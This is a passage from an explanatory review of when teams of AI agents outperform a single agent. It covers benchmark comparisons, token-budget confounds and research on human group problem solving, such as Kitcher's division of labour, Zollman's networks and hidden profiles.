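| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 32.2% | 36.3% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 34.2% | 36.5% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 36.9% | 38.1% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 38.3% | 39.8% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 39.9% | 42.3% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

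Tran and Kiela conclude that the single agent was best, or statistically tied for best, at every budget except 100 tokens, which was too small for useful reasoning in any arrangement. At 10,000 tokens, three of the teams scored nearly as well, but they used much more of their budget. On FRAMES, for example, Qwen3 scored 26.3 per cent both alone and as an ensemble, but used an average of 1,307 tokens alone and 5,571 as an ensemble.

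Their conclusion is slightly too strong. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue, debate scored higher than the ordinary single agent at every budget. Telling a single agent to consider several interpretations of the question before answering closed only part of the gap. At 10,000 tokens, debate scored 45.8 per cent, that agent 43.6 per cent and the ordinary one 42.8 per cent, and debate's published confidence interval does not overlap with either single agent's.

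Workers in the sequential teams saw the original question and all earlier results, so these teams avoided the main cause of the decomposition tax. They often made mistakes by straying too far from the question, whereas the single agent sometimes explored too little. In one comparison on 1,175 MuSiQue questions, a single Gemini 2.5 Flash agent correctly answered 124 that the sequential team missed, and the team correctly answered 72 that the single agent missed.

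### Budgets that were not really equal

The Gemini results are hard to interpret because Google's thinking budget setting is only a guide. When Tran and Kiela requested 100 tokens on FRAMES, Gemini 2.5 Pro's reported use averaged 84 tokens as a single agent and 281 as a sequential team. The team scored 65.4 per cent and the single agent 36.8 per cent, but the team's reported token use was more than three times as high.

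The reported token counts may also be misleading. On MuSiQue with a budget of 10,000 tokens, the reported count for Gemini 2.5 Flash was 1,687, but its visible reasoning came to about 359. The difference may be reasoning that Google does not display. For Gemini, Tran and Kiela could therefore match only the requested budgets. The two open-weight models had a hard token limit, and on MuSiQue a single agent using either model did better than any team at every budget from 500 tokens up.

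Tran and Kiela also used Qwen3 to test whether the sequential team catches up with a single agent whose context is degraded. When they replaced 30 per cent of the tokens with random ones, the single agent scored 24.3 per cent and the team 21.7 per cent. When they replaced 70 per cent, the team scored 22.5 per cent and the single agent 20.0 per cent. The team had a smaller lead when they blanked out 70 per cent of the words, and never had a clear lead when they deleted words or added irrelevant sentences.

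However, these changes affected the model's own reasoning and left the question intact, so the experiment shows how well each arrangement works with damaged reasoning, not with a long or confusing file. The team may have done better because each worker wrote out a result before the next began, so damage to one worker's reasoning did not directly affect the next.

### Six kinds of work

The questions in that experiment were short and required no tools. Kim and colleagues tested agents on tasks that required them to search, use software or act in a simulated world. They tried 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement, where the arrangement was either a single agent or one of four kinds of team. In the first kind, "independent" agents worked separately, and a program joined their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote. The second kind had a coordinator, the third discussed the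 task as equals, and the fourth combined a coordinator with discussion.

| Type of task | One agent's success rate | Best team, relative to one agent | Worst team, relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
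| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

These are relative changes, so the best financial team raised the success rate from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent. The average change over all the tasks and teams was −0.3 per cent.

The financial task divided naturally into parts. A single agent searched for news about a merger and then for company filings, without much depth. In a team with a coordinator, one agent studied news and regulation, another studied the filings, and a third studied the effect on operations. The coordinator then combined their findings. In the wall-building example, the Minecraft task was a short sequence of steps that one agent could carry out directly.

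Kim and colleagues estimate that adding agents tends to stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time. This rule held in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task from software repair and command-line work, but it is only a rough guide. On office tasks, a single agent scored well above the threshold and a team of equals still did slightly better. On command-line tasks, a single agent scored below it and teams gained almost nothing. The statistical evidence for the threshold also weakened considerably when they allowed for having only six types of task. Some decline in the benefit of adding agents is inevitable, because a strong agent leaves few failures for a team to fix.

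They report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a coordinator that checked the work. These figures are estimates, based on logs of the agents' work, of the extra effort caused by failures of coordination, not rates of wrong final answers. On average, independent teams failed on 63.0 per cent of tasks, 1.18 times the single agents' rate of 53.4 per cent. Teams with a coordinator failed about as often as single agents. The independent teams also did not vote on their answers, so their results are weak evidence about ordinary redundancy.

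Kim and colleagues built a statistical model to predict how well each arrangement would do. It explained about 37 per cent of the variation in results held back from the fitting (a cross-validated R² of 0.373). A much simpler version, using only the AI model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, explained 36 per cent, so the detailed measures of coordination added little. The full model picked the best arrangement in 87 per cent of held-back cases, but those cases came from the same six types of task used to fit it. It was much less accurate at predicting success rates on a type of task they had left out entirely.

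The budgets were probably not equal either. Kim and colleagues say they matched the total number of reasoning tokens. But by their figures, a team with a coordinator succeeded almost exactly as often as one agent, with less than a third as many successes per thousand tokens. The team must therefore have used about three times as many tokens, perhaps because messages did not count towards the budget. So the teams' gain on financial tasks may come partly from extra computation, and their losses on planning are even stronger evidence against teams than they appear.

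### Evidence in favour of teams

In *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026) found that teams did slightly better than a single agent when both used similar amounts of computing. They tested Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model, on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from many subjects. They estimated the amount of computing from the time needed to do the calculations and to move the model's data through memory.

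| Method | Best accuracy, at up to about 20 times the cost of one attempt |
|---|---|
| One attempt, reasoning step by step | 64.3% |
| Self-consistency (a vote among separate attempts) | 68.7% |
| Debate | 70.0% |
| Mixture of agents | 71.4% |

In a mixture of agents, several agents propose answers, the next layer of agents reads all the proposals and writes improved ones, and a final agent combines them. In this comparison, every agent was a copy of the same model. Debate scored 1.3 percentage points higher than self-consistency, and the mixture scored 2.7 points higher than self-consistency. Repeated self-revision did worse than a single attempt.

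With 1,000 questions, each score has a margin of error of nearly three points, but comparisons between methods are more precise because every method was tested on the same questions. Wunderlich and colleagues also tried many versions of each method and reported the best, which favours methods with more settings to vary. Extra computation helped more on difficult questions, where average accuracy rose from 8.4 to 17.4 per cent, than on easy ones, where it rose from 94.4 to 96.6. But those averages combine all the methods, so they don't show that teams in particular are better at hard questions.

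The study also did not include a model trained to reason at length, which might have done better by using the same budget for a single long attempt. Anchan and Sen work out when separate attempts should beat longer thinking. Suppose an agent is wrong 16 per cent of the time after thinking briefly, and longer thinking can reduce this to 8 per cent at best. Suppose also that with probability ρ all its separate attempts succeed or fail together, and otherwise they are independent. As the number of attempts grows, the error rate of a majority vote approaches ρ × 16 per cent, so voting is better than longer thinking when ρ is below about one half. For example, the limit is about 3 per cent when ρ is 0.2 and about 13 per cent when ρ is 0.8.

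Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* reports a much larger gain for a system released in 2025. A lead agent running Claude Opus 4 divided a question among agents running Claude Sonnet 4, which searched in parallel. The team beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2 per cent on Anthropic's own research test. When asked to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500 share index, the team succeeded by dividing up the companies, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

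This was not a matched comparison, because Anthropic's teams typically use nearly four times as many tokens as its single agents. Anthropic says that a single agent uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a team about fifteen times as many. On a test of finding obscure information online, the number of tokens used explained 80 per cent of the variation in scores, and Anthropic concludes that teams work mainly because they help use enough tokens to solve the problem. Teams still have an advantage if one agent can't use the extra tokens. In this system, a context could hold only 200,000 tokens, so several agents could together read far more than one. Anthropic considered teams a poor choice for tasks whose parts depend heavily on one another, including most programming.

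### Teams of late-2026 models

More recent models gain less from teams on at least one large task. Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, had GPT 6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 build 50 web applications from written specifications (*Do Agent Teams Pay Off?*, 2026). Each model worked both alone and as the leader of a team with up to five helpers at a time. Vals AI ran each arrangement once at medium and once at maximum reasoning effort.

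| Model and effort | Score: alone | Score: team | Cost per app: alone | Cost per app: team | Time: alone | Time: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 6 Sol, medium | 77.6% | 84.9% | $1.22 | $3.07 | 12 min | 12 min |
| GPT 6 Sol, maximum | 89.0% | 90.4% | $4.82 | $8.54 | 38 min | 28 min |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 91.5% | 91.2% | $4.08 | $9.10 | 20 min | 27 min |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 89.8% | 93.2% | $23.77 | $122 | 75 min | 174 min |

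Only the first of these differences in score is statistically significant, and it may reflect the extra spending. If a single GPT 6 Sol agent's score rose in a straight line with cost between the two effort settings, it would reach about 83.5 per cent at the price of the medium-effort team, close to the team's 84.9. This is a rough estimate from two points, but it suggests that teamwork accounts for little of the gain. A buyer could also do better by changing models, since a single Opus 5.5 agent at medium effort scored higher than GPT 6 Sol's maximum-effort team at less than half the cost.

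Most of the extra cost came from rereading, because each helper had its own copy of the specification and its own notes, and the system resent all of that text to the model with every call. GPT 6 Sol's leader divided the application within minutes so that the helpers could work at the same time. Opus's teams were slower because Opus usually wrote an agreement about how the parts would fit together, then sent out builders and testers in successive waves.

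Searching for security flaws in software suits a team better, because agents can examine different files without waiting for one another. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 45 agents with a shared forum looked for flaws in 15 open-source projects. According to *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese-language account of the study, with Claude Mythos Preview the coordinated agents found 266 flaws using about 27 million tokens, while agents working independently found 21 using about 6.5 million.

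That makes the coordinated group look about three times as efficient, but roughly half of the flaws it found were in code that the independent agents had not been asked to search. In the code that both searched, the two approaches used a similar number of tokens per flaw. They found only 12 of the same flaws, so using both would find many more than using either alone.

### Groups of people

In experiments with people, how well teams do also depends on the task, and these experiments distinguish speed from quality. In *Task complexity moderates group synergy*, Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues (2021) asked people to assign students to rooms while respecting rules and preferences. Adding students, rooms and rules makes the puzzle more complex without changing what kind of puzzle it is. According to *Empirica*, a paper on the software behind the experiment, participants first solved puzzles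 alone so the researchers could measure their individual skill. They later worked on puzzles in teams, whose members could talk by text and move different students at the same time.

Teams were more efficient than the most efficient of the people working alone on complex puzzles, but not on simple ones. Teams also found better solutions than all but the highest-scoring individuals. In a summary by MIT Sloan, Almaatouq advises managers who want a workable solution quickly to use a group for a complex problem and people working alone for a simple one. A manager who wants the best possible score, and can tell which solution is best, may do better to have several people work alone and keep the best result.

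Efficiency here depends on elapsed time. A team of three that takes ten minutes has used thirty minutes of people's time, so finishing before the fastest individual does not show that the team needed less work. The room puzzle also helps solvers by showing everyone all the relevant information and scoring each solution, which a drug review does not do.

### The features of a task that matter

Anchan and Sen describe a study by Jwalapuram and colleagues of six systems that automatically organise agents into teams, which found opposite results on different tasks. On difficult science and mathematics questions, self-consistency generally beat these systems, often at less than a tenth of the cost. Those questions are short, so dividing them frees little space in an agent's context.

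Another task in the same study was to work out investors' transactions from long tables of prices. Each investor's transactions depended on that investor's earlier ones, but not on anyone else's. An expert designed a team in which separate agents extracted the data and did the calculations for each investor, while an ordinary program coordinated them. GPT-5 scored 96.5 with this team, compared with 57.0 with self-consistency, and the team cost only 16 per cent more. The automatically organised teams gained at most 6.6 points and cost roughly two to five times as much.

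The expert's plan put each chain of dependent steps in one place and removed the irrelevant tables. The expert had to know in advance where the problem could be divided, and the reported cost does not include the expert's time. The agents also had to be good enough at solving their parts. With the same plan, gpt-oss-120B improved from 26.1 to 36.1, while the older GPT-4o improved only from 22.1 to 22.6.

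A team also saves less time when parts of the problem depend on one another. *Language model teams as distributed systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) reports that the benefit of adding language-model agents follows the laws that govern networks of computers, including Amdahl's law. Under this law, if a share f of the work can be done in parallel, n agents can finish at most 1/((1 − f) + f/n) times as fast as one. Five agents can therefore be at most 3.6 times as fast when f is 90 per cent, and 1.7 times as fast when it is half, even if communication takes no time.

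A team can also gain when its members can recognise progress and build on it. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026), agents shared their discoveries through a common folder. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles, a team of communicating agents matched the success rate of about four times as many agents working separately. Four agents also produced a 1,957-byte program for recognising handwritten digits, smaller than the best earlier human solution of 2,461 bytes. Anyone can check a program's size and accuracy, so the agents could tell which ideas were worth copying.

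Park and colleagues found that separate agents may do better when computation is limited or there is no clear measure of progress. The drug reviewers had no such measure. They could not have known from the file that they were getting closer to the antifungal until someone connected it with the liver injuries.

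## Should the agents think differently, and how much should they share?

Agents that share their findings can build on one another's progress, but they may try fewer approaches than agents that work separately. Research communities face the same tradeoff, and philosophers of science have modelled it for decades.

### Why someone should pursue the less promising idea

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They can study it with X-rays, or guess at structures and build models of them. They all think X-rays are more likely to work, so they all use them. If only model-building can reveal the structure, the group will never find it, even though each chemist made a sensible choice.

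In one version of Kitcher's model, a method with n workers succeeds with probability p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is its chance with unlimited staff and k measures how much each worker helps. To keep the algebra simple, he assumes that at most one method can succeed. With N workers in all, the best number to put on the more promising method is

N/2 + ln(p₁/p₂)/(2k)

Suppose there are 20 chemists, p is 0.6 for X-rays and 0.3 for model-building, and k is 0.2. The formula gives 11.7, so about 12 chemists should use X-rays.

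| Chemists using X-rays | Chemists building models | Chance that the group finds the structure |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 59% |
| 15 | 5 | 76% |
| 12 | 8 | 78% |

The twentieth chemist to use X-rays adds only 0.2 percentage points to the group's chance of success, whereas the first to build models adds 5.4. In a group of four or fewer, though, everyone should use X-rays, because each extra chemist using that method still adds so much.

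The argument also applies to one person working alone. A chemist with 20 weeks could spend 12 on X-rays and eight on models. If she got as much done in a week as anyone else, she would have the same chance of success as the team, whose advantage is that it finishes sooner.

### Rewards that spread people out

The group needs some way to get people to work on a method they consider inferior. Kitcher suggests ambition can do this. If the discoverer wins a prize, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to be the discoverer, a crowded method offers each person only a small chance of winning. In the example, selfish chemists would end up with 15 working on X-rays and five on models, which is nearly as good as the best split. Slightly too many choose X-rays because a newcomer gets the same chance at the prize as everyone else using the method, while adding little to its chance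 of success.

Ambition can fail to draw workers to a method that needs a critical mass of them, since nobody gains by being the first to switch. Kitcher notes that a laboratory director who can move a whole team at once may solve this problem.

In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), Michael Strevens explains science's priority rule, which gives the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first and little or nothing to those close behind. He argues that the rule steers researchers towards dividing their effort in a way that benefits society. The rule makes most sense when a second discovery of the same thing is worth little.

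But a second result is very useful if the first may be wrong. Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, objects that the priority rule discourages researchers from repeating one another's experiments, and that Kitcher and Strevens assume findings are more dependable than they are. Kitcher's chemists can recognise a correct structure, and they know each method's chance of success, an assumption Kitcher defends as an idealisation. The designer of an AI team can assign agents to methods without offering prizes, but still has to estimate those chances.

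### Varied teams and the best individuals

Kitcher's chemists differ only in the method they choose. Lu Hong and Scott Page studied agents that differ in how they search. In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), they report that a randomly chosen team beat a team of the best individual performers. They argue that the best agents in a large pool tend to resemble one another and so get stuck in the same places.

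In their simulation, 2,000 points lie on a circle, each with a value, and the agents look for the highest. An agent is a list of three different numbers from 1 to 20. The agent (12, 4, 13), for example, looks 12 points ahead and moves there if the value is higher. It then looks 4 points ahead of wherever it is, then 13, and repeats the list until none of the three steps would help. In a team, agents take over from one another until nobody can improve on the current point. There are 6,840 possible agents, and a team of ten chosen at random outperformed a team of the ten best.

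Hong and Page also proved a theorem with these conditions:

- An agent never moves to a lower value, and applying the same agent twice achieves no more than applying it once.
- No agent finds the highest point from every starting point.
- At every point except the highest, at least one agent would move.
- One agent is better on average than all the others.

According to the theorem, for some group size, a randomly drawn group will outperform an equally large group of the best agents from a big enough random draw.

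The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, argues that this result has almost no content. Suppose there are six kinds of agent, and a team is chosen by rolling a die 50 times. The team will almost certainly contain all six kinds, which together always reach the highest point. If the die is instead rolled 10,000 times and only the 50 best agents are kept, all 50 will be copies of the single best kind. By assumption, 50 copies do no better than one, and one sometimes fails. The random team wins because it contains every kind of agent, including the best.

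Thompson also found a mistake in the theorem. If two points have equal values, one agent may move from the first to the second and another may move back, which satisfies the third condition without making progress. Requiring every point to have a different value fixes this. She adds that the theorem is irrelevant to hiring because an employer can't clone applicants.

Developers can clone language models, so the theorem's point about filling a team with copies is valid for them, though obvious. The theorem doesn't show that they should add weaker models. Kohli's panel of nine language models, described earlier, never clearly beat its best member.

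Thompson's criticism of the simulation is less convincing. Hong and Page measure the diversity of two agents by how many positions their numbers differ in. Thompson built teams with the highest possible diversity on this measure, and they did worse than a typical random team. She concludes that randomness, not diversity, explains the result. But the measure treats (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as completely different, although both agents use the same three steps.

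Thompson's lists of agents suggest a better measure, which is the number of different step lengths a team has. Her ten best agents have ten between them, and her ten random agents have 19. If values are random, the probability that a point is higher than all m points within reach is 1/(m + 1). The best agents would therefore get stuck at about one point in 11, and the random agents at about one in 20. Variety helps here only because it gives the team more points to check. Thompson notes that a program that checked all 2,000 points would beat both teams.

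A later replication, *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that Hong and Page's models don't reliably show when. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* reports that earlier experiments found diversity matters more for estimating quantities, while individual ability tends to matter more for difficult technical or mathematical problems.

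### How bad luck can bury a good idea

Even a varied group can lose its variety if everyone reacts to the same early results. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, by the philosopher Kevin Zollman, gives the example of four medical researchers who know how well an old treatment works and must decide whether a new one is better. Researchers A, B, C and D initially put the probability that it is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each uses the treatment they currently favour, so only C and D try the new one.

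The new treatment is in fact better, but any one experiment has a 40 per cent chance of suggesting otherwise. Suppose that C and D both get misleading results and tell everyone. By Bayes' rule, the four probabilities fall to 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. Everyone now favours the old treatment, and using it gives them no evidence about the new one, so the group permanently abandons the better treatment. If D had not heard about C's result, D's probability would have been about 0.56, and D would have kept testing the new treatment.

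This can also happen later, after some initial success. If further experiments are equally informative and the researchers share every result, they give up once misleading results outnumber accurate ones by two. The chance that this ever happens is (0.4/0.6)², or 44 per cent, the same as the risk for D working alone. If C and D instead keep their results to themselves, C gives up with probability 67 per cent and D with probability 44 per cent, so both give up only 30 per cent of the time. The drawback is that A and B keep using the old treatment until somebody tells them about the new one.

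Zollman simulated larger groups of researchers in three arrangements. In a cycle, each researcher sees only the results of two neighbours. A wheel is a cycle with one member connected to everyone, and in a complete network everyone sees everyone's results. Groups in a cycle reached the truth most often and groups in a complete network least often, but the complete network was much faster. Among all possible networks of up to six researchers, those with fewer connections were generally more reliable but slower.

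Disappointing results for the new treatment changed about four times as many researchers' minds in a highly connected group of six as in the most reliable group of six. When only one researcher was still testing the treatment, the highly connected group was almost three times as likely to have no one testing it in the next round.

### When less sharing helps

Zollman's effect depends on how hard the treatments are to tell apart. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated the simulations under a wider range of conditions. In the original, the old treatment worked 50 per cent of the time and the new one 50.1 per cent, and each researcher ran 1,000 trials per round. At those rates, a batch of 1,000 trials makes the new treatment look worse than the old one about 46 per cent of the time. If the new treatment works 52.5 per cent of the time,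 this falls to about 5 per cent.

For groups of ten, the cycle's advantage was under two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51 per cent of the time, and zero at 52.5 per cent and above. Larger batches of trials and larger groups also reduced the advantage. With 100 researchers and the original 50.1 per cent success rate, the complete network was right 99.12 per cent of the time after an average of 20 rounds. The cycle was right every time, but took 1,977 rounds.

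Restricting communication therefore helps only when evidence is scarce, which makes it an odd remedy. Rosenstock and colleagues prefer to let everyone see all the data and make sure somebody keeps testing the unpopular option. Stubborn or exploratory researchers would ensure this, as would a rule requiring more data before anyone rejects a theory. In a related model, complete networks did better than cycles when agents tried the less favoured option often enough.

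*Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* (Smaldino, Moser and colleagues) argues that sparse networks, stubborn members and noisy messages often help because they all preserve a variety of solutions for a while. The variety has to be temporary, since a group that never converges gets no benefit from its best idea.

Experiments with people partly support this. Stafford describes one in *When less (communication) is more (collective intelligence)*. People who always saw one another's answers explored too little, but they all benefited when somebody found a good solution. Groups that saw the answers only every third round struck the best balance between exploring and sharing good solutions. However, in a 2012 experiment by Mason and Watts, groups did better in networks that spread information quickly, even on complex problems.

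### Networks of AI agents

*Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026) repeats Mason and Watts's experiment with AI agents. Sixteen copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, searched a grid of about 10,000 squares for the highest payoff. In each of 15 rounds, every agent saw the choices and payoffs of three neighbours. The experiment used eight networks with the same number of links, which differed only in how many links a discovery had to cross to reach everyone.

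Without further instructions, the agents began at the centre of the grid in 7,677 of 7,680 cases. Sixteen agents therefore learned only as much in the first round as one would have, and the choice of network made no detectable difference. Adding one sentence that told the agents to choose their first square at random raised the average payoff by 9.4 points out of 100. The choice of network then made a difference, but the best and worst networks were less than three points apart.

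| Agents | Games in which the group found a payoff of at least 99 | Choices that copied a neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Default instructions | 25–54% | 77% |
| Random first choice | 62–76% | 86% |
| Simple statistical search programs | 91–99% | 74–75% |

Faster networks earned more, the opposite of Zollman's result, and harder landscapes did not change this. But the score was the average payoff over all rounds, so it rewarded speed. By the last round, the network no longer mattered. The agents could also return to any part of the grid at any time, and one visit revealed a square's exact payoff, so bad luck couldn't mislead them about it.

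Teams that answer questions show a pattern closer to Zollman's. *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) found that accuracy on a broad test of knowledge was highest with a moderate number of connections between agents. Mistakes spread when there were too many connections, while having too few kept useful ideas from spreading. *Dynamic Trust-Aware Sparse Communication Topology for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Consensus* (2026) reports that a system that chose its connections during the discussion beat a fully connected debate while using fewer tokens. Such comparisons can mislead, because changing the network usually also changes how much the agents communicate, as *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) points out.

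A connection also matters only if the agent uses what it receives. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) models agents that each start with an independent estimate and attend most to prominent sources. If nearly everyone listens to one agent, the group can be worth as few as two independent estimates, however large it is. If agents attend equally to everyone they hear from, and all hear from the same number of others, every estimate counts fully. In tests with language models, groups moved from herding to good collective judgment as the agents spread their attention more widely.

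In this model, a fully connected group does as well as a cycle, provided attention is wide. This differs from Zollman's result because all the evidence exists at the start, so the only danger is ignoring some of it. In Zollman's model, researchers can also stop producing the evidence they need. None of these AI experiments recreated that situation, so they don't test his explanation, though they support the general point about lost variety.

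They also varied the connections and instructions, not the mix of models. Simulations in *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network* (Gomez and Lazer, 2019) suggest that the best arrangement depends on how agents differ. Agents with different abilities did best when placed next to one another. When agents differed in knowledge, grouping similar ones worked best in the long run because it kept the whole population more varied.

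*A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) puts several of these ideas into practice with about ten thousand AI researchers, organised into laboratories that compete for computing time. "Mavericks" propose risky work, "followers" extend promising results, and "skeptics" try to refute them. The laboratories present results at occasional conferences, which gives different approaches time to develop before everyone sees which is ahead. One laboratory in the system reported a way to train language models to the same quality with about 30 per cent less computation, but others that tested the idea disagree. Asaria and colleagues have not yet compared the system with a simpler team or a central planner given the same computing budget.

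### One agent with several hypotheses

A single agent can get some of these benefits by keeping several hypotheses open. In Zollman's example, D abandons the new treatment as soon as it seems more likely than not to be worse. If D instead kept testing until the chance that the treatment is better fell below 1 per cent, misleading results would have to outnumber accurate ones by 13 before D wrongly gave up. The risk of that happening would drop from 44 per cent to 0.5 per cent. But if the new treatment really is worse, D would need 65 experiments on average to reject it, instead of ten.

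Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026), in *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, simulate agents that each hold rival theories at once. Their example is the eighteenth-century dispute over burning. According to the phlogiston theory, burning releases a substance, so solids should lose weight, whereas the oxygen theory implied that they could gain it. Each agent scores a theory on how well it predicted an observation before the agent adjusted it to fit. A theory therefore loses support for a failed prediction even if the agent can explain the failure afterwards.

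When the simulated evidence changed to favour oxygen, these agents became uncertain for a time and then switched theories. Agents with a single model only adjusted their numerical estimates. In another test, half the agents observed changes in weight. The other half observed only how much gas a burning substance absorbed, and both theories made the same prediction about that. All the agents initially gave the two theories equal probability. When they shared only what each theory predicted, those observing gas came to favour phlogiston and those observing weight came to favour oxygen. When they also shared how strongly they supported each theory, both groups came to favour oxygen.

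The simulated agents were given both theories at the start, but the lone drug reviewer would have had to think of the antifungal explanation before keeping it open. A colleague with different training might have suggested it sooner. Adding more language models is less likely to help, because they tend to have the same ideas. In one study that Asaria and colleagues cite, about 95 per cent of 4,000 research ideas from language models were duplicates.

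## Do agents who work together correct each other's errors or spread them?

A colleague can suggest an explanation that one person missed, but can also talk that person out of a correct one. Groups do best when a correct answer is easy to defend once someone has stated it.

### A puzzle that groups solve

In the Wason selection task, which the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1966, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to decide which cards to turn over to test the rule "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". Many people choose E and 4, but the answer is E and 7. The 7 would break the rule if it had a vowel on the back, whereas turning over the 4 can't reveal a violation because the rule allows consonants to have even numbers too.

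In a 1998 experiment by the psychologists Moshman and Geil, about 9 per cent of people solved the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle, when working alone. When people discussed it in small groups, 70 to 80 per cent solved it. Later experiments found smaller gains, from 9 to 50 per cent in one by Maciejovsky and Budescu, and from 20 to 63 per cent in one by Hugo Mercier's team. Voting would not have produced these gains, because if five people each independently have a 9 per cent chance of being right, a majority of them will be right less than 1 per cent of the time.

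Psychologists say that "truth wins" when a group solves a problem whenever at least one member can. If 20 per cent of people solve the puzzle alone, a group of four includes a solver 59 per cent of the time and a group of five 67 per cent, so truth wins would account for Mercier's 63 per cent. Moshman and Geil's groups did better than truth wins would predict. With 9 per cent of people solving it alone, a group would need about 15 members to have a 75 per cent chance of including a solver. Some of their groups must therefore have worked out an answer that no member had at the start.

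Claidière, Trouche and Mercier, in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, found that the right answer spread through large groups when people could argue about it, but spread little or not at all when they could only show one another their answers. Mercier attributes such results to people being more demanding of other people's arguments than of the ones they produce themselves. Disagreement gives them more of other people's arguments to judge, which they do well.

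In *Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning*, Mercier, Trouche and colleagues asked American, Indian and Japanese participants, European managers and psychologists of reasoning to estimate how well individuals and groups would do on the puzzle. Every sample underestimated how much discussion would help, even after hearing the correct answer explained or solving the puzzle in a group.

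A group settles on the correct answer only if someone who has it can demonstrate to the others that it is correct. On the card puzzle, one sentence about the 7 is enough. Psychologists call problems of this kind intellective. They call a problem judgmental if people share no system of logic that would settle the answer, as when choosing a job candidate.

### What only one member knows

On a problem that calls for judgment, a group can fail even when its members together know all the facts they need. *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) gives the example of three people choosing between two options. Seven equally convincing points favour A and four favour B, but the members know different points.

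| Member | Points for A | Points for B | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | B |
| Y | 1, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | B |
| Z | 1, 6, 7 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | B |
| All three together | 1 to 7 | 1 to 4 | A |

This arrangement is now called a hidden profile. Since all three members prefer B, no way of counting their votes could select A. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* makes the same point with the example of a criminal suspect. If everyone knows the same two incriminating facts and each person knows a different exonerating one, the group convicts even when votes are weighted by confidence. The members can find the better option only by telling one another what they know.

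Stasser and Titus tested whether people in a group pool what each of them knows. Students read about three candidates for student president and then discussed them in groups of four. Candidate A had eight good points, and each rival had four. When every student read all the information, 83 per cent of groups chose A. In another condition, each student saw only two of A's good points, although the group as a whole had all eight. These groups tended to choose whichever candidate most members had favoured before the discussion. Judging by what students remembered afterwards, the discussion had reinforced their distorted picture of the candidates.

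Their explanation begins with chance, since a fact that everyone knows has more people who might mention it. Suppose each member in the table mentions any point they know with probability 0.3, independently of the others. A point that one member knows then comes up 30 per cent of the time, and a point that all three know comes up with probability 1 − 0.7³, or 66 per cent. On average, the group hears 2.6 points for B and 2.5 for A, although A has nearly twice as many points in its favour. The discussion favours A only if members mention more than about 38 per cent of what they know. People also tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer, which moves the discussion further towards B.

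Lu, Yuan and McLeod confirmed the pattern in a 2012 meta-analysis of 65 such studies. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* reports their finding that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision with a hidden profile than when all members had all the information. Larger groups talked for longer and spent more of that time on what everyone knew. The researchers in these experiments arranged the facts to mislead the groups, so the results don't show how often real committees face such an arrangement.

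Group members need to share what they know, but sharing may not be enough. In *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998), groups of three had to work out which of two professors had received a teaching nomination. They talked more about what they all knew, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt had people read their own partial information, then a written discussion that contained all the facts. They still hardly ever found the best candidate, because they judged the new facts by how well these fitted their first preference. Later experiments suggest that almost half of real groups would fail for this reason even if they exchanged every relevant fact.

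### Debate between language models

In 2023 Yilun Du and colleagues proposed a simple form of debate for language models. Several copies of a model each answer a question, then read one another's answers and revise their own, usually for a few rounds. Early reports of better arithmetic and fewer factual errors made the method popular. But these debates usually end in a vote, and the vote alone might explain the improvement.

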